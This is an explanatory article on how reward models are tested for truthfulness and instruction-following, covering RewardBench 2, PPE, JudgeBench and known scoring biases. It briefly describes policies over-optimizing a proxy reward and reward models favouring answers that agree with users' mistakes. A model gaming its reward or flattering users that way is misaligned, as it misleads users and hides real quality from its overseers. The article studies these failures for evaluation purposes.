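# How reward models are tested on truthfulness and complex instruction-following

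## What is a reward model, and why test it on truth and instructions separately?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges how good an answer to a prompt is, usually by giving it a single number. Developers of language models use reward models when nobody can write a formula for quality. For example, people can read two drafts of a condolence letter and pick the better one, though no short program can grade them. A model can learn to predict which draft people would pick, and can then judge far more answers in their place than they could read.

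A reward model's mistakes affect anything that relies on its scores, so researchers test reward models directly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and answers where the better answer is already known. Recent benchmarks have separate sections for two abilities: telling a factually correct answer from a false one, and telling whether an answer follows a detailed instruction.

### Two uses for a score

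The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. A language model generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The language model, called the policy model, does not change. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *UltraFeedback* with UltraRM, a reward model they had trained. They tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. A single answer per prompt won 76.5% of the comparisons, the better of two won 84.6%, and the best of sixteen won 91.5%. GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and supplied many of the ratings used to train UltraRM, so some of the gain may come from a closer fit to the way GPT-4 judges answers.

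The other use changes the policy model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labelers first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The labelers then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the policy model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits the size of each adjustment to keep training stable.

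The quantity that PPO raises in this recipe is the score minus a penalty:

score − β × log(probability of the answer under the current policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

An answer that has become much more probable than it was at the start loses some of its reward, and β sets how much. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a policy trained hard against a proxy tends to over-optimize it, so the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Best-of-N sampling limits this danger because it leaves the model unchanged and uses the score only to choose among N of its answers.

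### From comparisons to numbers

Labelers supply comparisons, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Only the difference a − b matters. It equals the log odds that a person prefers A, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A score of 0.4 can't be called good or bad until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero.

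Training data for this formula are pairs, each with a chosen answer (the one the labeler preferred) and a rejected one. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's actual choice. With a as the chosen answer's score and b as the rejected one's,

loss = −log P(A over B) = log(1 + exp(b − a))

In an example from Cui and colleagues, UltraRM scored two sampled answers to the question of what the @ symbol does in Python. It gave −0.73 to a wrong answer and 0.42 to one that correctly described decorators, with a working example. The difference is 1.15, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.15)), or about 0.76, that a person prefers the correct answer. If a labeler did prefer it, the loss on this pair is −log 0.76, or about 0.28. Equal scores would have given a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the two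 scores had been swapped, the loss would have been 1.43 and the correction to the model's weights about three times as strong, because the slope of the loss is the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome (0.76 instead of 0.24).

When annotators also record how much better one answer is, the loss can include a margin. Llama 2's developers subtracted this margin from the score difference, so that a pair rated 5 and 2 needed a wider gap than a pair rated 4 and 3. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled those pairs individually into the data, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step.

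A model built this way is a scalar reward model. It has the architecture of an ordinary language model, but the last layer, which would predict the next word, is removed or bypassed. A small linear layer instead converts the model's internal state at the final token into one number.

The alternative is a generative judge, a language model that writes out its verdict. The simplest version requires no additional training. A developer prompts an existing model to compare two answers, explain its choice briefly and end with a letter indicating the winner or a tie. One widely copied prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and warns against favoring an answer for its length or for coming first. A judge can also rate one answer at a time or pick the best of several. Generative judges are attractive in practice because a developer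 can rewrite the criteria in plain words, whereas a scalar model's score combines criteria in proportions set by its training comparisons.

Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail trained reward models on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) supports this, but only by a small margin. A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored highest at 84.1, followed by two generative judges at 82.1 and 80.5.

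### How the tests count

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first broad benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers independently, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins. Random scoring would give 50%.

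RewardBench 2 made the items harder by setting one chosen answer against three rejected ones. The reward model succeeds on an item only if the chosen answer outscores all three, and the share of successes is the best-of-4 accuracy. Random scoring now gives 25%, because each of the four answers is equally likely to get the highest score. This is higher than the 1/8 chance of winning three independent coin flips because all three comparisons use the same score for the chosen answer, so a high score helps in each.

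A best-of-4 accuracy of 40% is better than chance, which is 25% with four answers and 50% with two. A model fails an item if even one rejected answer scores too high, including when the chosen answer beats the other two. So a model with 40% best-of-4 accuracy may have ordered as many as 80% of the individual pairs correctly (all the pairs in the 40% of items it got right, and two out of three in the rest). Malik and colleagues wanted the lower chance level because it leaves more room between chance and the scores of strong models, which matters most on hard subjects.

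### One score, two failures

A preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why, which is a problem when answers can fail in unrelated ways. In one RewardBench 2 item, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. The chosen answer traces the word to the Greek *politikos* and includes the emojis. The rejected answers give the same origin but leave out some or all of the emojis, so they are true but don't follow the instruction. Another answer could put an emoji after every sentence but wrongly derive the word from a Latin term for war. If each answer gets only a single score, either kind of flawed answer can rank above the other, depending on how much the people behind the training data cared about facts and how much about formatting.

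That weighting is a choice, and it can change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues told their InstructGPT labelers to prioritize helpfulness when the criteria conflicted in the training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The labelers also rated the overall quality of each evaluated answer from 1 to 7 and ticked separate boxes for made-up information, failing to follow the correct instruction and satisfying an explicit constraint. The evaluation of the policy model therefore recorded truthfulness and instruction-following separately, while the reward model learned only from the rankings.

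Cui and colleagues moved the distinction into the training data. They collected about 64,000 instructions, had four models out of a pool of 17 answer each one, and prompted GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- **Instruction-following:** the answer fits the goal of the task and its restrictions on style, format or method.
- **Truthfulness:** the answer agrees with the instruction and with real-world knowledge, and doesn't contradict itself.
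- **Honesty:** the answer expresses uncertainty where the model doesn't know.
- **Helpfulness:** the answer is useful, informative and correct.

They split the rating up because a request for overall quality is ambiguous, though the categories still overlap, since a false answer can lose points for both truthfulness and helpfulness. Truthfulness, which the benchmarks usually call factuality, is whether an answer's statements match the world, while honesty is whether they match what the speaker believes. A model that repeats an error it has learned may therefore be honest but wrong. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness because they had no way to infer a model's beliefs.

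UltraRM, trained on the separate ratings together with some older datasets, predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.0% across four test sets. A version trained on GPT-4's single overall rating reached 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one test set, which compares answers to open-ended questions, where the accuracies were 65.2% and 62.0%. This is weak evidence that separate ratings help, because GPT-4 rated four answers side by side when it gave the separate ratings but one at a time when it gave the overall rating. Seeing the answers together could by itself have made its ratings more consistent.

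To train a reward model on their ratings alone, Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspects into one score, which also removed the separation between them. An answer rated 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness and 4 for each of the other two aspects scores 3.75, and so does an answer with the 5 and the 2 swapped.

### How the benchmarks came to separate them

The first RewardBench had four main sections. Chat (358 items) paired good answers with clearly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) contained trick questions and answers that looked polished but responded to a slightly different prompt. Safety (740) tested whether the reward model favored refusals of dangerous requests without favoring refusals of harmless ones. Reasoning (1,431) paired correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. A fifth part collected older preference test sets and counted half as much as each main section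 in the final score. Lambert and colleagues gave it less weight partly because annotators disagree so often on those sets that accuracy on some of them peaks between 60% and 70%.

RewardBench lists incorrect facts among the verifiable reasons for preferring one answer to another, but none of its sections tested factuality specifically. It tested instruction-following mainly in the Chat Hard section, where the typical rejected answer responds to the wrong request. That is a more basic failure than answering the right request in 300 words when the limit was 200.

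Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It tests truthfulness and instruction-following in separate domains. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users.

| Domain | Prompts | What sets the chosen answer apart |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models, judging separately, both found it accurate |
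| Precise instruction following | 160 | It satisfies a constraint added to the prompt, which a short program checks |
| Math | 183 | Its solution is correct |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the guidelines for that kind of request require |
| Focus | 495 | It responds to the question as the user put it |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally correct answers |

Five of the six domains use best-of-4 accuracy. The sixth, Ties, uses prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the correct answers. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count as much as the 475 on facts.

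Separate scores matter when comparing models because two models with similar overall averages can differ widely on each ability. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, an openly available reward model, scored 78.5 on factuality and 37.2 on precise instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model prompted to act as a judge, scored 67.4 and 57.5 respectively. Both gaps are larger than ten points, which is more than chance would plausibly produce with this many prompts. Their overall averages are one point apart, at 76.7 and 77.7.

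## How is a reward model tested on factual truthfulness?

To test a reward model on factual truthfulness, researchers need answers that differ in accuracy and little else, and they need to know which answer is accurate. The second is harder because most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. Benchmark builders can get reliable labels by using exam questions, or use more realistic questions and accept some doubt about the labels.

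Malik and colleagues chose realistic questions for the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2 and used two language models to produce the labels. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality has the scores that correlate most closely with how well a reward model picks answers in best-of-N sampling.

### Building an item

The unreleased user questions come from WildChat, which collects people's ChatGPT conversations with their consent. Reward models were unlikely to have been trained on these questions, but the finished benchmark is now public, so this is less certain for newer models. The team used classifiers to help sort the questions by topic and quality, inspected them by hand, and made sure that none overlapped with twenty widely used benchmarks.

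Nine language models then wrote answers: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Tulu 3, plus Mistral 7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Some answers are natural, meaning the model just responded to the question. For the others, the team added a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the user's message) telling the model to make subtle factual errors.

GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The team then built each item by randomly picking one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. They also tried taking all four answers from the same model, but this made no clear difference to the difficulty. Reward models' scores on the different versions correlated at above 0.85.

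For the second check, Malik and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of each item's four answers. They discarded the item if Claude's choice differed from the answer GPT-4o had labeled accurate. This removed about 30% of the items, so the remaining 475 must have come from a pool of nearly 700. They also spot-checked examples by hand.

This account follows the paper's appendix, which is probably the better guide to what the team did because it is more specific and gives the share of discarded items. In the main text, Malik and colleagues describe a stricter procedure, in which both models judge the accuracy of the answers independently and an answer gets a label only if they agree. If Claude only picked the best of four answers, as the appendix describes, its agreement shows only that it ranked the chosen answer first. It might still have seen a mistake in that answer,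 or found nothing wrong with one of the other three.

The item counts don't quite match either. The paper's overview table lists 475 Factuality items, while the appendix lists 213 with natural errors and 269 with planted ones, for a total of 482. The dataset in circulation has 475, according to the breakdown in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026). The appendix figures may predate a last round of filtering, but a difference of seven items would hardly change a model's score.

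### An example from cricket

One user asked, "What are the basic differences between TEST Cricket and One-Day Cricket?" The chosen answer introduces the two formats and sets out the key differences. The three rejected answers cover similar ground, with these mistakes along the way:

- One invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test cricket and extra points for fours and sixes in the one-day game.
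- Another correctly gives each team two innings, but then adds a time limit of 90 minutes per innings. Test matches run for up to five days, and a single innings can take more than one of them.
- The last has each team playing at least four innings. Four is the most that both teams play between them.

A reader who knows nothing about cricket might still be suspicious of the bat-smacking bonus. The other two errors look just like the correct statements around them and appear well into the answer. A scalar reward model has no reference text and can't look anything up. To mark these answers down, it must have learned the rules of cricket during training and give that knowledge more weight than fluency, layout and length. A low score on the subset can mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that it gives that knowledge too little weight.

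Each label applies to a whole answer, so an answer with nine correct statements and one false one gets the same label as an answer that is wrong throughout. The score therefore doesn't show whether a reward model penalizes serious errors more than trivial ones. The falsehoods tested are wrong statements in otherwise useful explanations, the kind of error that ordinary users are most likely to miss.

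### Planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones

Malik and colleagues compared three versions of the subset. The rejected answers all contained natural errors in the first version, all came from models told to make mistakes in the second, and were a mix of both in the third. Reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors, which suggests that they are fairly good at recognizing deliberate mistakes. The team still kept deliberate mistakes in the final subset because natural errors alone would have yielded too few items.

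In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already objected to planted errors on principle. They argued that when benchmark builders alter a good answer or rewrite a prompt to force a mistake, they bias what the mistakes look like and where they occur. A model told to write something false may make a conspicuous error. When a model makes a mistake unprompted, the mistake is usually on a point where the truth is obscure, and the false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones.

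Natural errors are also the kind a reward model has to detect in practice, since nobody instructs the policy model to lie during RLHF. But 269 of the 482 Factuality items use planted errors, according to the appendix, so a reward model that scores 80 on the whole subset would probably score lower on natural errors.

The labels may explain part of the difference. Unprompted errors that are hard for a reward model to detect are also hard for GPT-4o to detect, so GPT-4o's labels are likely to be less reliable on natural answers. In some of the apparent failures on these answers, the reward model could have been right and the label wrong. Comparing scores alone can't show how much of the difference comes from wrong labels and how much from natural errors being subtler.

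### What agreement between two models is worth

Requiring agreement removes most of the mistakes that only one labeler makes, and a rough calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose that each item has exactly one most accurate answer, that GPT-4o and Claude each find it with probability g, and that when they miss it, they land on any of the other three equally often. If their mistakes are independent, then

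P(agree) = g² + (1 − g)² / 3

The two models agreed on about 70% of the items. Setting P(agree) to 0.70 gives g ≈ 0.83, so each model alone would be wrong on about 17% of items. Both would give the same wrong answer on about 1% of all items, or 1.4% of the items the team kept. Labels with that error rate would be adequate for comparing reward models.

The check assumes that the two models make errors independently, which is unlikely. Language models learn from much the same text, and a popular misconception appears in it many times. If GPT-4o and Claude have both learned a misconception, both will prefer the answer that repeats it, and the item will pass the check. Filtering also increases the share of such items. If 5 in every 100 candidate items contained a shared misconception, all 5 would remain after the check removed 30 others, making up about 7% of the 70 left. On these items, a reward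 model gets the point only if it shares the misconception.

The models that checked the answers were also closely related to some of the models that wrote them. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o that labeled the answers was one of the nine models that wrote them. Another of the nine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a predecessor of the model that made the second check. A model that makes a factual error when writing will tend to accept the same error when grading. Malik and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models used as judges favor their own writing, and they found that scalar reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were built on. Drawing answers from many models reduces the effect of any one such preference, but it doesn't help with an error that GPT-4o both wrote and approved.

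One of the two preference datasets that Malik and colleagues used for training consists of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A reward model trained on them could do well on Factuality partly because its judgments resemble GPT-4o's.

Some of the items the team discarded must have been ambiguous or badly built, but others were probably just difficult. The test keeps only questions that two strong models from 2024 and early 2025 agreed on, so it leaves out many of the obscure facts on which language models are least reliable.

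A check against outside sources would catch some of the shared misconceptions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required the people labeling preference data for training to use a search engine whenever a comparison involved checking facts. That takes far more labor per item than prompting a second model. Malik and colleagues reviewed every math item by hand, but for Factuality they relied on the two models and spot checks.

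So the labels are good enough to show that one reward model is much better than another, but they're less useful near the top of the scale. The highest score in mid-2025, 87.2, corresponds to about 61 failed items, and an unknown number of those failures could be due to labeling mistakes.

### What current reward models score

Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge in two ways. They showed it all four answers and asked for the best, and they also had it rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. Separate ratings often produce ties. If the correct answer tied for the top rating, the judge got half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, which is what guessing among the tied answers would earn on average. The published figure for each judge comes from the method that worked better for it.

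Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores in *Beyond Rubrics*. They tested general-purpose models as judges, first with a plain prompt and then with an "evaluation skill", a document that explains how to compare answers and what to prioritize. They developed this guidance on 100 Factuality items and tested it on the rest, averaging the scores over three runs.

| Reward model | Type | Factuality score | Reported by |
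|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative judge | 87.2 | Malik and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.6 | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative judge | 82.7 | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative judge | 75.5 | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative judge | 73.3 | Malik and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with guidance | Generative judge | 84.4 | Yue and colleagues |
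| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | Generative judge | 69.1 | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, with guidance | Generative judge | 64.3 | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | Generative judge | 52.2 | Yue and colleagues |

With 475 items, chance can shift a score by three or four points either way. The gap between the top two is within that range, but the gap between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to dismiss as chance. Random guessing would score 25, and some very small reward models score only slightly higher. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a baseline reward model built on Qwen3-1.7B scored 27.6, and one trained from the same base model with a different method scored 51.0.

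Larger models tend to score higher, but size alone doesn't determine the ranking. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scores nine points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini is the stronger model for general use. Some of this gap must come from how the models use their knowledge when judging, because a model can have the relevant facts and still prefer the wrong answer.

The clearest case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made the second check. It had picked the chosen answer as the most accurate in every item the team kept, yet it scored only 73.3 on those items when tested as a judge. Part of the drop may be chance, since a language model's verdicts can vary between runs and the team kept only the items where Claude had picked the chosen answer. The instructions also differed. For the check, Claude had to find the most accurate answer, but as a judge it had to find the best one or rate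 each answer alone, so other qualities could outweigh a factual error.

The DeepSeek results fit this reading. Written guidance added 15 points without changing the model's weights, so the model must already have had many of the necessary facts. But Yue and colleagues derived the guidance from labeled items in the same subset, so some of the gain may come from matching the labelers' habits rather than from detecting errors better.

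Teams also run the test differently, so small differences between their reported scores mean little. Yue and colleagues had about 375 items left after setting 100 aside. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a fixed subset of 300 items. Its prompt puts factual accuracy first, and the four answers appear in up to seven different orders. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* uses ratings from 1 to 10, like one of Malik and colleagues' procedures, but breaks ties conservatively to avoid rewarding judges that can't separate the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as a whole as not yet saturated.

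### Questions with an answer key

Exam questions avoid the problem of unreliable labelers. Frick and colleagues used them in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with five sets of tasks whose answers a program can check. Two test knowledge: MMLU-Pro covers general academic subjects, and GPQA has difficult science questions. The others cover mathematics, code and instruction-following.

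For each set, the researchers took up to 500 questions and had four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) answer each one 32 times. Language models sample their words with some randomness, so a model often gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others. A program compared each final answer with the answer key. This gave the researchers right and wrong answers by the same model to the same question, without anyone having to invent mistakes.

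They dropped questions that a model always or never answered correctly, and usually also those it answered correctly in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of attempts. The lower limit guards against lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, since a right option reached through nonsensical reasoning is a poor example of a correct answer. They drew five pairs from each remaining question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so a reward model that guessed would score 50%.

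In 2024 Claude 3.5 scored highest on both knowledge sets, with 81% on MMLU-Pro and 63% on GPQA. The best scalar model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 77% and 59%. Claude got its top scores with a judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, but fell to 66% and 56% with one from AlpacaEval. A baseline that judged answers by length scored 48% on both sets, so length was not a useful guide to correctness.

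GPQA remains difficult for many reward models. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them, including two of their own that generate a spread of possible scores for each answer. All eight scored between 52.7% and 57.5% on GPQA, a little above guessing, and between 53.9% and 67.7% on MMLU-Pro. Most of the eight are small or were already old by then, and stronger ones exist. Averaged over all five PPE correctness sets, the better of Wang and colleagues' two models scored 63.8, while Liu and colleagues report 75.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

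A response is labeled incorrect here if it gives the wrong final answer to a question with one right answer. The error can come from a missing fact or a slip in reasoning, and the label is the same either way. The label doesn't cover the explanation, so a response that makes a false claim about chemistry but picks the right option counts as correct. In the Factuality subset, the same claim should put a response in the rejected pool.

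Malik and colleagues also warn that a reward model test built from MMLU or GPQA questions is open to contamination, because developers use those benchmarks to evaluate the language models they train. Malik and colleagues' own unreleased prompts avoid this problem, but the labels for those prompts are less certain.

JudgeBench also relies on objective correctness, but takes its answers from stronger models. Wang and colleagues describe 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair is labeled with the correct answer. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 51.6% as a judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The better of Wang and colleagues' reward models scored 55.8%.

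A likely reason for these low scores is that a model that gives both a right and a wrong answer to the same question is unreliable on that fact. That model, or another with similar knowledge, is likely to be unreliable again when judging between the two answers. JudgeBench therefore concentrates on falsehoods that are plausible to a capable model. Higher scores are possible here too. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored 73.4 across the whole benchmark, though that figure includes mathematics and code as well as knowledge.

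### Small differences in content, and answers that must match a document

In RewardBench 2, the four answers in a Factuality item usually come from different models and can differ in tone, length and layout as well as in accuracy. RM-Bench varies those features on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe it as having 1,327 items, each with three chosen and three rejected answers to one prompt. The chosen and rejected answers differ subtly in content, while length, formatting and style serve as distractions. Pairing every chosen answer with every rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt, ranging from easy to hard.

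RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can catch a small error in an answer that is otherwise hard to tell from a correct one. It also tests whether better presentation can make up for the error, since length and formatting are known to sway reward models. But the benchmark covers code, mathematics and safety as well as facts, and Yue and colleagues counted just 129 distinct cases in its chat section. An overall score, such as the 82.6 that Liu and colleagues report for their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model or the 73.1 for GPT-4o, therefore can't be read as a factuality score.

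All of these tests compare an answer with the facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and the language model answers from them, an answer can also fail by stating something the documents don't support. Avoiding such statements is usually called faithfulness. Malik and colleagues list RAG-RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark, as a test of reward models in retrieval-augmented generation.

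An answer can be true without being faithful to the document it is supposed to draw on. Suppose a cricket club's handbook sets 40 overs per innings for its one-day matches, and a member asks an assistant with access to the handbook how long an innings lasts. "Fifty overs" is correct for one-day internationals but contradicts the handbook. If the handbook contains a misprint, a faithful answer will repeat it. To judge faithfulness, a reward model has to compare the answer with the document, and a person who knows nothing about cricket could check the label by reading both. To judge truth without a document, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which in the handbook example would favor the wrong answer.

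## Why do reward models sometimes score a false answer above a true one?

A reward model can score a false answer above a true one because it lacks the knowledge needed to detect the error, or because another feature of the answer affects the score more than the error does.

### Errors the model can't detect

A scalar reward model without search tools, which some newer systems add, can only penalize an error that conflicts with knowledge encoded in its parameters. Most of that knowledge comes from the language model it is built on. If the parameters encode nothing about a claim, the reward model can't tell the true version from the false one, so it ranks the answers by their other differences.

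Very short answers give some idea of how often this happens, because they leave little room for style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions about general facts, academic subjects, school mathematics and assorted reasoning tasks. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is an 8-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained, and one is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

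In one experiment, each option completed the same sentence, "The answer is ...". The published averages imply that the three 8-billion-parameter models scored the right option above a wrong one in roughly 73% to 76% of pairs. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so in about 59% of pairs, and the DeBERTa model in about 50%, the same as chance.

Two of the Skywork models were trained with the same pipeline, one on a small version of Qwen3 and the other on a large one. The larger model scored about 17 points higher, and most of that difference must come from its base model's greater knowledge or reasoning ability. The questions include arithmetic and logic, so the scores don't measure factual knowledge alone, but they do show that even strong reward models often make mistakes when they can't use style to tell answers apart.

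### What preference pairs teach besides truth

Training pairs don't record why an answer won, so a reward model can lower its training loss by giving higher scores to any feature that winning answers tend to share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in 2,500 pairs from an earlier Skywork preference dataset. Annotators had chosen the answer with list-style formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer used it, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it.

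The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into reward points. Suppose a reward model's only input were whether an answer was formatted as a list. It would minimize its loss by scoring formatted answers higher by log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. A real reward model has much more information, so its bonus will differ, but the arithmetic shows how the two causes combine. With a bonus of 0.64, a formatted false answer still outscores a plain true one if the factual error lowers its score by only 0.5. If the model doesn't detect the error at all, there is no penalty, and even a tiny bonus is enough to put the false answer ahead.

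*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is longer, with bold text and an enthusiastic opening, and falsely claims that an "autumn hormone" turns leaves red. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. That difference of 0.0156 corresponds to a 50.4% probability that a person prefers the false answer. FsfairX barely distinguished the two answers, so the formatting needed only a small effect to put the false one ahead.

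### Changing one feature at a time

Natural answers can't show how large these bonuses are, because a longer answer usually also contains more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built counterfactual pairs, in which two answers to the same question differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness.

A language model rewrote an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature again. The team compared the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original answer, so that both texts would contain the traces that rewriting leaves.

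The team made pairs for 100 questions per feature and gave them to four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges. Three people also compared the answers in each pair. The researchers then calculated two rates:

- **Skew:** the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration:** the share of pairs in which the model's preference contradicts the majority of the human judges.

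The reward models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs and longer ones in 60.1%. People also liked the structured answers, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. In the pairs testing vagueness and jargon, the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, they disagreed with people 39.4% of the time on average.

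Of the five features, vagueness matters most for truthfulness. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the specific answer is that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer lists general benefits for weight, health and well-being. A reader could check the specific answer and perhaps find it wrong, but the vague one contains little to check. The researchers suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to falsify. A reward model trained on those choices would then favor answers that reduce the risk of error by leaving out specific claims.

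The generative judges also departed from human preferences, most of all on length and vagueness. The study compared both kinds of model with what people preferred, without checking whether the preferred answers were true. It therefore shows which features could outweigh a factual error, but not how often they do.

### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Fein and colleagues used correctness as the standard. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school math problems 100 times each, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would rank the original and expanded versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

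| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the well-known bias toward long answers. It can't distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, and it appears accurate only when the correct solution is longer. The four newer models are biased toward short answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove the bias toward long ones, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. Malik and colleagues' model scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one in 44% of cases.

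The last column shows what happens after a correction inside the reward model. The researchers averaged the model's internal states for long correct solutions, did the same for short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. Before the model computes its score from a state h, they remove the part of h that lies along this direction:

corrected state = h − (p · h) p

Here p is the direction, written as a unit vector. The long rewrites might also contain new mistakes, which would justify some of the lower scores. But removing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models, so length must account for much of the drop.

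Strong reward models still have other biases. Their accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list in the prompt. For the Skywork model built on Llama, moving the correct option from first to last changed accuracy by 24 points on school math, but by about three points or less on the other three question sets. Strong reward models also score an answer higher when it agrees with a user's mistaken suggestion.

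Fein and colleagues also found that scores rise or fall with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations average only about 0.1 in magnitude, though some are between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers treat this as contamination, but some of it could reflect quality, because some language models write better answers than others.

### Confident wording

An answer can also score higher because it sounds confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced this tendency to human annotators. They asked nine chatbots multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express their level of certainty. Among the answers with confident phrases, 47% were wrong. They identified training on human feedback as a key contributor to this overconfidence, and found that annotators were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty.

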